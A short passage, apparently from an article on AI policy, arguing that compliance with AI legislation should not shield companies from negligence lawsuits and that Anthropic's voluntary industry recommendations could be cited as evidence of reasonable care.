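He adds that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits if it fails to take reasonable care. This could give the voluntary documents some legal force. If a model caused a disaster, the victims' lawyers could cite Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry as evidence of what reasonable care required. A company that foresaw this might follow its recommendations or publish fewer of them.
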